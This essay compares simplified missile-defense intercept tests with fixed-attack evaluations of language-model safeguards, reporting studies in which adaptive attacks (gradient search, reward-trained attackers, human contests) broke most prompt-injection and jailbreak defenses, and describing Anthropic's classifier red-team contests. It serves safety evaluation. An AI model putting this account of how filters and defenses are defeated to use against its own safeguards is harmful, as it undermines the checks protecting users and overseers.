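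The tests ran at low speed because the planned booster was behind schedule and the developers substituted a slower one. The kill vehicle and the target approached each other at 7.4 kilometers per second, but the real system would have to work at nearly twice that. In the July 2001 test, the kill vehicle first detected the target at a distance of 700 kilometers, about 95 seconds before impact. At double the speed, it would have had about 47 seconds to observe, select and steer toward its target.

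The kill vehicle's sensor sees a narrow cone of space. If the cone is one degree wide, two objects a distance *s* apart fit inside it only while the kill vehicle is more than about *s* / 0.0175 away, where 0.0175 is one degree in radians. In the July 2001 test, the warhead and the balloon were about 5.5 kilometers apart. Seen from the side, they would have stopped fitting in the cone at a range of roughly 300 kilometers, more than 40 seconds before impact. Gronlund and colleagues infer from the Pentagon's briefing that the missile released them almost in line with the kill vehicle's view, which an attacker would have no reason to do. In that arrangement, they appeared less than a kilometer apart and stayed in view together until about the last 8 seconds.

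The early intercept tests used the same trajectories and the same planned collision point, 230 kilometers up, although the system would have to intercept missiles at altitudes from about 130 kilometers to above 1,000. They also took place at the same time of day, a few hours before sunset, with the sun behind the kill vehicle. Identical conditions help engineers compare flights, but they can't show how the system would handle surprise, darkness or unfamiliar angles. Spinardi notes that as late as 2007 every target had flown the most fuel-efficient path, although steeper and flatter paths can cause special problems for a defense.

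The decoys in these tests looked unlike the mock warhead, and their appearance was described in advance. The balloon in the first three intercept tests was about six times as bright to the kill vehicle's sensor as the mock warhead. The slightly smaller balloon that followed was probably more than three times as bright. The two small balloons added in 2002 had appeared a half to a third as bright as the warhead in the 1997 fly-by. A simple rule, such as ignoring anything much brighter or dimmer than expected, could have passed these tests. The small balloons added objects to the scene but didn't make the warhead harder to pick out.

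In July 2000, the decoy balloon failed to inflate, which made clear how much the defense relied on advance descriptions. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the organization, said in front of a television crew, "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected." He called this an unexpected problem for the system. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its booster, so nobody found out how serious the problem was.

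In the 1999 test, a balloon decoy may have helped the kill vehicle find the warhead. A faulty instrument left the kill vehicle pointing the wrong way, and it detected the bright balloon first. As it homed in on the balloon, the warhead came into view nearby, and the kill vehicle switched targets. The Pentagon's independent testing office later judged that the kill vehicle would probably have found the missile's upper stage, and then the warhead, without the balloon.

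When testing resumed in 2006, the targets flew from Alaska and the interceptors from California. Wright says the agency left out decoys in 2006 and 2007 because the geometry was new. In 2008 it included decoys, but they failed to deploy. These flights covered a wider range of trajectories but did not test whether the system could tell a warhead from a decoy.

In the 2017 test, the mock warhead spun smoothly and gave off a constant signal. A tumbling warhead's signal flickers, which could make the warhead much harder to hit. Early plans included several tests against tumbling warheads in 2001 and 2002, but by the end of 2018 the agency hadn't flown one.

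Gronlund and colleagues thought a young program could reasonably repeat its tests, use a beacon and postpone realistic decoys. They objected to the low speed and the neat arrangement of objects because these weakened the one thing the tests were supposed to demonstrate. They pointed out that the Pentagon already had a faster booster, which it used to launch the targets. The same distinction is useful for judging any scripted test. It is ordinary engineering to simplify conditions that a test isn't meant to examine, but a success is hard to interpret if the thing under test was simplified too.

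### The case for walking before running

Kadish called his approach "walk-before-you-run". Adding one difficulty at a time requires more flights but makes each failure easier to explain. If engineers add harder decoys, a higher speed, a new trajectory and darkness all at once, and the interceptor misses, they may not be able to tell which change caused the miss. With flights months apart, they could spend years finding out.

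The failures of the early 2000s give this argument some support. In December 2002 the kill vehicle didn't separate because vibration had broken a pin in an electronic circuit, and in February 2005 corrosion and outdated equipment in the silo prevented a launch. Realistic decoys would have taught the engineers nothing in either test. But simplifying the tests had also hidden the pin fault, which the engineers hadn't seen on earlier flights because they had used foam to soften the vibration.

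Safety restricts the tests too. The Pentagon can't fire test interceptors from Fort Greely in Alaska, where most of GMD's interceptors are based, because they would fly over American territory. Planners also have to keep debris away from satellites and populated places, which was reportedly why the early collisions happened at such low altitudes. Getting safety clearance for each new trajectory takes time.

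Cost limits the number of flight tests. According to Spinardi, the builders of Safeguard, a nuclear-armed missile defense that the United States briefly operated in the 1970s, flew 165 development tests of its interceptors. Nobody proposes that many for GMD because each test costs too much.

Developers therefore rely on simulation. The Missile Defense Agency's *Test and Targets* explains that flight tests provide data to check computer models, which can then simulate an engagement many times to estimate effectiveness. Ground tests connect real equipment to simulated threats and cover conditions that the agency can't afford to reproduce in flight. Kadish told Congress in 2004 that the agency didn't rely on intercept tests for its final assessment of reliability and performance.

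Defenders of the program also say that critics exaggerate how much a real attack would surprise the crews. In The Daily Signal, Henry Obering, Kadish's successor, and the defense analyst Rebeccah Heinrichs argued that the locations of North Korea and Iran are known, that intelligence agencies would probably notice launch preparations, and that physics limits the paths a missile can take. They also warned against judging a test only by whether the interceptor hit, which is fair because engineers can learn more from a miss that exposes a broken part than from another hit on an easy target.

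Philip Coyle, who headed the Pentagon's independent testing office from 1994 to 2001 and later became a leading critic of GMD, accepted much of this reasoning. He told Congress in September 2000 that early developmental tests always contain artificial features, some for collecting design data and some for safety. Because of these features, he said, the tests could not have supported a decision to deploy the full system even if every one had succeeded. The case for simple early tests is also weaker if the harder tests are repeatedly delayed.

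### When every test became a public demonstration

Spinardi tries to explain why they slipped. On December 17, 2002, six days after the first failure in more than two years, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin deploying GMD by 2004. The Pentagon would field the existing system, then improve it in steps. The administration argued that a limited defense was better than none and that operating it would speed up learning.

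The order changed what a failed test meant. Before deployment, a miss was a setback for an experimental program, but afterwards it suggested to Congress, the public and foreign governments that the country's actual defense didn't work. Spinardi uses the sociologist Harry Collins's term "public experiment" for a test that has to convince an audience as well as inform engineers. These purposes conflict because engineers learn most from tests the system might fail, but tests it will pass reassure an audience most easily.

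There is good evidence for this shift. In 2001 Kadish said that "if we do not fail occasionally, we are not pushing the envelope sufficiently". After the failures of 2002 to 2005, an independent review team advised the agency to give successful missions the highest priority, noting that successful tests might discourage enemies from building or using missiles. By 2006 a general at the agency was summing up its approach as "Test to verify, not to discover". That September, the agency announced its next flight as a test of sensors, although the interceptor was on course to hit. One of Spinardi's interviewees attributed this caution to politics.

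American law also didn't ensure realistic testing. It normally requires realistic operational tests before a weapon enters full production, but the Pentagon didn't classify the first GMD deployment as a full-production decision. Congress ordered an operationally realistic test by October 2005, but the Missile Defense Agency didn't carry one out.

The timing is a problem for Spinardi's account, however. The organization had dropped the difficult decoys by 1999, more than three years before Bush's order, so deployment can't have caused that change. A broader version of the argument fits better. The early intercept tests were already informing President Clinton's decision on whether to deploy, so on this view the pressure was there from the start and deployment strengthened it.

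Fear of failure explains only part of what followed. The agency had a technical reason to omit decoys when it changed launch sites, and it planned to include them in every intercept test from 2008 to 2014. It also moved on to faster and longer-range targets. But the program made little progress on discrimination, the part that depends most on the opponent. The agency's report to Congress on the 2014 test rated the discrimination task near the minimum on its own scale, about the same as in earlier tests.

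### The argument over decoys in 2017

On May 30, 2017, a GMD interceptor hit a target of intercontinental range for the first time. Breaking Defense reported that Vice Admiral James Syring, director of the Missile Defense Agency, described the test as a copy of an operational scenario that worried the agency. A week later he told Congress that the test was "an exact replica" of what the United States would face if North Korea attacked.

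The Los Angeles Times (2017) found several differences between the test and a real attack. For the test, the agency had placed one powerful radar on Wake Island and another on a ship under the target's expected path. Together they could follow the target from shortly after launch. In a real attack, the curve of the Earth would soon hide the missile from the similar radars in Japan, and the ship might be weeks away from a useful position. The crews also knew to within several hours when the target would fly. The test took place in daylight, and the target moved more slowly than a missile flying from North Korea to the mainland United States would.

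The sharpest disagreement was about the decoys. Stone (2017), in *Lack of real-world testing raises doubts on U.S. missile defenses*, reports that Coyle examined the public video and thought the decoys looked like "specks of sand" beside the bright mock warhead. The kill vehicle could therefore easily have avoided them. Lieutenant General Sam Greaves, who succeeded Syring, answered that the agency "tests against the types of threats we expect our adversaries could employ".

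Greaves's answer doesn't contradict Coyle's observation, because a dim decoy might be exactly what American intelligence expected from North Korea. But Greaves didn't say that the decoy resembled the warhead, and an agency spokesman declined to tell the Los Angeles Times whether the decoys resembled what the United States would expect to face in an attack. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that GMD can ignore an object much dimmer than a warhead, but not that the test exactly replicated an attack, because an opponent who had seen the same video would know to avoid that kind of decoy.

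They also disagreed about whether daylight mattered. Coyle said that GMD had never hit a target at night. Greaves replied that the system's radars don't need the sun. That is true, but the kill vehicle finds its target by infrared. Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, pointed out that sunlight warms the objects and makes them brighter against cold space.

The spokesman had good grounds to reject the charge that the test proved nothing, because the target had flown farther, and the interceptor had closed on it faster, than in any earlier GMD test. Within days, the Pentagon's testing office raised its assessment of GMD from a "limited" to a "demonstrated" capability, but only against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

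### Testing in 2025 and 2026

DOT&E kept that qualification in its fiscal 2025 report, where it credits GMD with a demonstrated capability against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures", provided that the full network of sensors supports it. The office doesn't define "simple" in the public report. The condition about sensors also matters, given how carefully the agency had placed its radars in 2017.

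DOT&E reported no live GMD intercept attempt in fiscal 2025. In June 2025, a new radar in Alaska tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile and passed the data to GMD, which then simulated the intercept. This tested the radar and its connections, but not the kill vehicle's ability to tell the target from other objects.

In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the agency's master test plan because it lacked the resources for future flight tests. One major reason was a shortage of ships to collect test data. The agency has since received full funding to replace one ship and partial funding to replace a second. The replacements are due to be fully operational around 2030 and 2031. An agency that wanted to run harder tests would therefore still have needed equipment it didn't have.

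Every year since fiscal 2021, DOT&E has repeated its warning that test targets lag behind real threats. It recommends *parametric* targets, whose features testers can vary systematically to explore many versions of a threat instead of one. That would bring missile testing closer to a search for weak points. DOT&E also says the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability rather than to be operationally realistic.

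Simulation can't yet replace difficult flight tests. Many of the agency's models still lack independent approval, and DOT&E says testers need realistic intercepts to check them, so the models depend on some of the same flights they would replace. In fiscal 2024 the agency stopped funding a detailed simulation of the whole missile-defense system, and it did not restore any funding the following year. DOT&E considers a full assessment of the system's effectiveness impossible without such a tool.

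Golden Dome, the much larger missile shield that the Pentagon began planning in 2025, has started with a different kind of test. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first two large tests, one of them in June 2026 at White Sands in New Mexico, focused on software and on the links between sensors and weapons. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the program's deputy head, said they also covered greater distances than any earlier tests of their kind. This is a sensible place to start for a system that has to connect equipment from several military services, but a working link between a radar and an interceptor doesn't show that either can recognize a disguised warhead.

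Gibson said that his office wanted "to learn where failure is" and promised bigger and more complex tests over the following year. Kadish had said much the same in 2001. Companies hoping for contracts watched Golden Dome's first tests, and in August 2026 the program's funding for the next year still depended on Congress.

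## What fixed attack sets missed in AI defenses

Up to 2025, most researchers who proposed defenses for language models scripted their tests too, although cost was a much weaker reason for them to do so. They used static attack sets, or ran a standard attack program at its usual settings, and reported how few attacks succeeded. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released a study in which they attacked twelve of these defenses. It later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a major computer-security conference.

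### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers had already made this mistake with image classifiers. More than a decade ago, they found they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a cat that a leading model labeled guacamole with 99% confidence.

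Many groups proposed defenses and published good test results. In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting doctored pictures. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues broke many defenses that had looked strong against fixed attacks, and in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that the developers of those thirteen had already used adaptive tests, which were evidently too weak to reveal the flaws.

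Some of the errors were simple. Carlini describes a published defense whose classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures and apparently did even better under its developers' own attack. He changed one character in their code, which reversed the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Image defenses were easy to test in principle, because one mathematical method finds nearly all their weaknesses. Carlini said he could judge such a defense in two days but knew of nobody who could do the same for a language model. Trying a list of old prompts takes less work than a proper search for weaknesses, which helps explain why so many researchers used such lists instead.

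### Twelve defenses, attacked again

The twelve defenses belong to four families:

- *Prompting* defenses add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks which parts the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that a program has tuned to prevent harmful answers.
- *Training* defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) retrain the model on examples of attacks.
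- *Filtering* defenses (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) are separate classifiers that look for attacks.
- *Secret-knowledge* defenses rely on a hidden check. Data Sentinel tests whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspect text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and treats any action that occurs in both runs as a sign of injection.

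Nasr and colleagues tested RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks and the other ten defenses against prompt injections. They defined three levels of access, in which the attacker could see the model's weights and internal workings, only its outputs and their probabilities, or only the final text.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker and chose the ones they expected to work best against each defense. The first was a program that used the model's gradients to calculate which changes to a text would help the attack. The second trained an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. The third had a language model propose variations and kept the most promising. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who competed for $20,000 in prizes.

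The reward-trained attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the same kind of attacker got past it every time.

Nasr and colleagues ran the search program against the other eight defenses on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks with injections planted in the material the agent reads. For comparison, they also ran AgentDojo's standard fixed attack. The table shows the fixed attack's success rate, followed by that of the adaptive search. MetaSecAlign is itself a retrained model, so it has its own column.

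| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
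| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, close to the 5% in the table but far below the 96% that the search achieved.

Against the two prompting defenses, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to at least 95% with adaptive ones. The 1% comes from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack worked 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so Spotlighting appeared to add little protection even against the fixed attack.

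PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, at 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a filter.

Contestants collectively beat every challenge in the human contest. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, the program succeeded in 69%, while the people together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the program had only one run. Among individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

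A defense that somebody eventually beats may still make attacks much harder. In one contest scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON failed under the standard that Nasr and colleagues set, but a drop of that size would matter to a company whose attackers get only a few tries. The drop comes from a single scenario, though, and didn't appear with every model.

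Nasr and colleagues caution against ranking the defenses by these rates. They mostly tested each defense the way its developers had, so 100% against Circuit Breakers and 71% against PIGuard don't measure the same thing. They also assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, so the percentages are a poor guide to how an attacker with little of it would do.

The researchers left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before reading untrusted material, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. The twelve failures are therefore strong evidence against defenses that try to recognize or resist malicious text, but not against every defense.

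### How a weak defense earns a good score

Developers often build a defense using the same kind of attacks they later test it on. RPO's developers, for example, tuned its wording on previously generated attacks. A defense built this way can learn little beyond what those attacks look like.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes R2D2, a model whose developers trained it against GCG, an attack that tries to make a model begin its answer with a set phrase. R2D2 held up fairly well against other attacks that aimed for such a phrase, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which has another language model rewrite the whole request. In broader tests on *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defenses against prompt injection, those that worked on one benchmark often failed on others.

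An attack made for older models may fail against a newer one even without a defense, and any defense being tested then gets credit for the model's own resistance. In the GPT-5 Mini column, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defense, so every defense got a perfect score. Ma and colleagues found a similar result with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time on the undefended model, too rarely for any defense to show a meaningful improvement. Testers can catch this problem by always reporting the result without the defense.

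Attacks that beat one model also usually fail against others of the same generation. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) recorded 62 successful attacks on three leading models and replayed each attack three times against each model. The attacks succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% against the other two. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

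Some developers test with an attack program instead of a fixed list of attacks, but they use an existing program and don't adjust it to the defense. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured how much that adjustment matters. One defense they tested blocks text that a language model finds improbable, which catches the gibberish that the attack program GCG tends to produce. Strings tuned without regard to this defense succeeded in 24% of cases on one agent and 22% on another, while strings tuned to get past it succeeded in 76% and 61%.

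Zhan and colleagues tested eight defenses, and the adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against each one. Even without a defense, the original injections had succeeded only 9% of the time against one of the two agents. A detector from Protect AI flagged 61% of the original attacks on each agent, but only 1% and 10% of the adapted ones. The conditions favored the attacker, because the testers had the weights of both the agents and the defenses, the agents ran on small and now old models, and each defense was tested alone.

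A small budget or a programming error can also make an attack look weak. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling one invisible space character in GCG lowered the attack's success rate by 28%. A developer who makes that mistake has little reason to look for it, because they were hoping for a low success rate.

In a typical static test, the model answers one prompt and the tester moves on, but a real attacker reads the refusal and tries again. Jain and colleagues built 21 scenarios to measure how much trying again helps the attacker. In one, the attacker tries to get a reviewer to accept a scientific paper, and in another, it tries to get a coding assistant to reveal a previous user's password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender across 945 contests of up to 15 rounds.

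| Defending model | Beaten in round 1 | Beaten by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. The rates were still rising when the contests stopped, and the attacking models sometimes refused to attack, so a more determined opponent would probably do better.

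Extra tries alone don't explain the increase. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, every attacker had 15 tries, but only some could see their earlier attempts and the replies. Those attackers won 13 of 36 contests, while the others, who had to start afresh each time, won none. A fixed list of 15 prompts therefore isn't equivalent to an opponent who can learn from 15 attempts.

Each round normally opened a new conversation, so the defending model had no record of earlier probing. When Jain and colleagues gave it a record of earlier rounds, the attackers' success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% on another set of contests. A developer who scores only single conversations may miss both how much attackers gain from learning and a simple way to reduce that gain.

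**Graders make mistakes.** *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares the verdicts of models that grade jailbreak tests with people's verdicts on the same 596 answers. Three general-purpose models acting as graders caught between 6% and 65% of the answers that people considered harmful. If an attack succeeded in 50 of 100 attempts, the grader that caught the fewest would count 3 successes and the one that caught the most would count 32 or 33, ignoring false alarms.

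An attacker can also fool the grader. In the same study, attacks on a specialized classifier reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts. Nasr and colleagues' reward-trained attacker got high scores for text that hadn't achieved anything, so they checked every successful attack by hand.

Grading errors can also make a defense look weaker than it is. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 answers that an automated grader had marked harmful and found only 1,437 of them harmful. Such errors most inflate the measured success of attacks that make thousands of tries. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker who makes 200 tries has an 87% chance of at least one false success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for these errors. The study didn't review answers that the grader had marked safe,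 so it doesn't show how many harmful ones the grader missed.

Even an exact rule for counting successful attacks can be too narrow. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successful attacks in their 945 contests when they checked each answer for specific violations. When they searched the whole output for forbidden information, they counted 152. In some of the additional cases, the output only repeated what the attacker had supplied, so neither count is clearly correct.

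### The defenses that held

If adaptive testing defeated everything, it would be of little use for choosing between defenses. But some defenses have done well under it.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses against a modest attacker who could see only whether an injection had worked and had six rounds to revise it. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 28% with this one, and the rate against a filter called DataFilter rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Defenses that limit what an agent may do, instead of trying to spot malicious text, mostly did better. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from and stop untrusted content from steering consequential actions, so rewording an injection doesn't help if their rules are right. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the agent's completion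 of ordinary tasks the most. ROPE reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. Several of the researchers who ran this test also designed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be valuable.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split. An attacking program tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from models under nine defensive setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This was an easier task than most, because code can search a reply for a known secret but can't search for "dangerous advice" in the same way.

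The result of an adaptive test also depends on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues measured a 71% failure rate for PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a program that could make up to 800 queries and see the filter's confidence score. Ma and colleagues, with fewer queries and less feedback, measured 28% on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found rates of up to 50% on a small open model for a group of defenses that included PIGuard. A developer could quote only the 4.6% and truthfully say that PIGuard had passed an adaptive test.

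### What fixed sets are still good for

One good reason for developers to keep fixed attack sets is *regression testing*, which means rerunning old tests after every change to catch faults that have come back. A model update can accidentally weaken a safeguard. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness had improved for some kinds of harm and worsened for others between versions. A fixed set is well suited to detecting such changes because every version faces the same attacks.

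The replay experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests how to build a fixed attack set. Developers should include attacks that have beaten their own system, since attacks borrowed from other models seldom worked. They should also run each attack several times. A third of the replays failed even against the same model, so a single failure doesn't prove that an update fixed the problem.

Fixed attack sets still fairly measure protection against people who copy old attacks, as long as the set resembles what those people use now. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful in practice because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

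Fixed attack sets also have advantages in cost and comparability. Beyer and colleagues, who criticize current practice, acknowledge that small test sets let researchers try ideas quickly and can reveal large effects. Ma and colleagues object that Nasr's attacks often needed a person's help, which makes them hard for others to repeat. A fixed set gives everyone the same test. If a defense can't stop published attacks, researchers know it is insecure without hiring specialists to test it.

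Developers can also report a good score without overstating it. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to resist injections, claims robustness only against static attacks. Its developers also tried an adaptive attack program, but it couldn't improve because it never received a useful signal about which attempts were better. They left those failed attacks out of their robustness results rather than present them as a success for the defense, and described resistance to adaptive attacks as an open question.

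## Building a test attacker that adapts

The attack program that failed against RAISED couldn't improve because it received no feedback on which attempts were better. A test attacker can fail for many reasons unrelated to the defense, so testers need to design the attacker as carefully as developers design the safeguard. They have to decide who attacks, what the attackers know, what they learn from each try, how long they continue, what they are paid for and who judges the results.

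Anthropic has published detailed accounts of several such tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to write example requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

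### The first tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic began by paying outsiders to act as a *red team*, a group that attacks a safeguard to test it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that the company invited 405 people, nearly all from a pool of about 800 applicants, and that 183 of them took an active part. They tried to find one method that would get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten dangerous questions. The paper estimates from usage logs that they spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a 90% interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

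The participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. When answers had to match that model's detail, the best report had five that qualified, and the best participant had six across all their reports.

The prototype that achieved this result also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That was too much for a commercial product, so the company built an improved version. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed by 23.7%, but the main evidence for its strength was an automated test. Synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against a model without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In January 2025, therefore, one version had withstood the human attackers and another had kept refusals low, though a reader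 who skims the abstract could easily credit both results to one system.

Anthropic then opened the contest to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. Participants tried to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. The post doesn't make clear whether the classifiers were the prototype or the improved version.

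Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the contest. Four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had planned a five-day contest, it would have reported that nobody had passed.

### Choosing the attackers

Testers can hire a few experts, hold an open competition or run an automated search. Experts know which attacks have worked elsewhere and can work closely with a developer. Davies says his team at the UK AI Security Institute has tested OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Anthropic's classifiers, and in each case helped fix the flaws it found. But there are few such experts, and the members of a small team may all miss the same attacks.

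An open competition brings in ideas that a small team would miss, but it also attracts many people who contribute little. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people passed the first level and only four passed the last. Total hours overstate how thoroughly the system was tested, because many beginners can spend a lot of time trying the same familiar tricks.

Automated search costs less per attempt, can continue long after a person would get bored, and can run again after every change to the defense. But it needs a score that shows which attempts are getting closer. People can make progress from a hunch, which may be one reason human contestants together broke every scenario in the subset where Nasr and colleagues' automated search broke 69%.

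Testers who can afford all three should start with the cheapest. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to attack their own defense by hand first, since the person who designed it is often best placed to find its weaknesses. An automated search can then look for the remaining easy breaks, so that the developer pays people to attack only the defenses that survive. Those people should be at least as skilled as the attackers the developer claims to stop, because a failure by novices is no evidence that experts would fail, while a failure by experts is good evidence about novices too.

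### What the attackers know and see

Test attackers should know the defense's design by default. Sharma and colleagues described their system's architecture to participants, and Nasr and colleagues urge companies to give human testers details of every defense. How much this information helps attackers varies. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defense that runs an agent twice and compares its actions. Even without information about the defense, their search succeeded 76% of the time on one model. A search given full details of how MELON works succeeded 95% of the time, so secrecy had provided some protection.

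A developer may reasonably fear that a detailed description of its safeguards will leak to real attackers. It can ask a small expert team to sign a confidentiality agreement, but such an agreement is harder to enforce in an open contest. If the developer withholds details, it should say which ones when it reports the results, because the test then covers only attackers who don't know them.

Test designers must also decide how much feedback to give the attacker. In Anthropic's first contest, participants learned which of their answers had reached half the detail of an unguarded model, and for most of the program they could then try once more. In the public challenge, an automated grader judged submissions during the contest. A real criminal would get much less help, because they could only check a recipe by following it, which is slow, difficult and dangerous. Generous feedback therefore makes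 a failed attack stronger evidence that the safeguards work, but it also makes a successful attack weaker evidence that criminals could do the same.

Prompt-injection tests can exaggerate attackers' feedback even more. Nasr and colleagues' contestants watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text, but a real attacker who hides an instruction on a web page may never learn whether any agent read it. If the budget allows two tests, one should give attackers as much feedback as possible and the other only what a real opponent would get.

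Testers also normally keep their accounts after setting off alarms, and Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the public challenge. Both arrangements help attackers but keep the test focused on one filter. The company would need to test its monitors separately to learn whether it would notice and stop somebody who makes thousands of suspicious requests.

### Budget and stopping rule

Testers should fix the budget in advance and record it in hours, money and number of queries, since none of these describes the effort well by itself. Even counting queries takes care, because some participants in a contest might have joined to use the model for other purposes. For this reason, in later contests Anthropic counted queries only from participants whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time.

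Stopping a test attacker because it has made no progress for a while is tempting but risky. When Nasr and colleagues' reward-trained attacker was tested against Data Sentinel, its scores were uniformly low at first. Midway through training, it came across a few examples that partly worked, improved rapidly and went on to beat the defense every time. If the training had been stopped early, the defense would have looked perfect.

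A better rule is to stop only when the attackers have used up the agreed budget or refuted the claim. If they are still making progress when the budget runs out, the testers should report that. If the test is meant to measure how hard the system is to break, it should continue after the first success, which may have been luck, until there are enough successes to show how long a break usually takes.

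### Paying for the right attack

Test attackers look for the attacks that earn them the most money. Sharma and colleagues scaled rewards by the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 a report. An answer counted in full once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had no financial reason to improve it further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found more powerful attacks with stronger incentives.

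The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps in the protection. His objection applies more to the headline result than to the data. Anthropic also paid for partial successes, and Sharma and colleagues report that nine submissions answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. A reader concerned about narrow jailbreaks would give those nine more weight than the fact that no submission answered all ten.

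Anthropic later shifted its rewards further toward universal jailbreaks, raising them for those attacks and cutting them for attacks that answered fewer questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes contests with a top reward of $35,000 and a bonus for each answer that had at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail. These rewards suit a test of the claim that no universal jailbreak exists. They also give participants less reason to report narrow jailbreaks, so a fall in such reports could result from the change in rewards.

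### Keeping builders, attackers and graders apart

People who built a defense usually hope the attack on it will fail, so they should give others the design and a list of the weaknesses they suspect, and let them attack it. In GMD's early intercept tests, the organization responsible for the defense also chose the decoys, and it dropped the ones its kill vehicle had struggled with.

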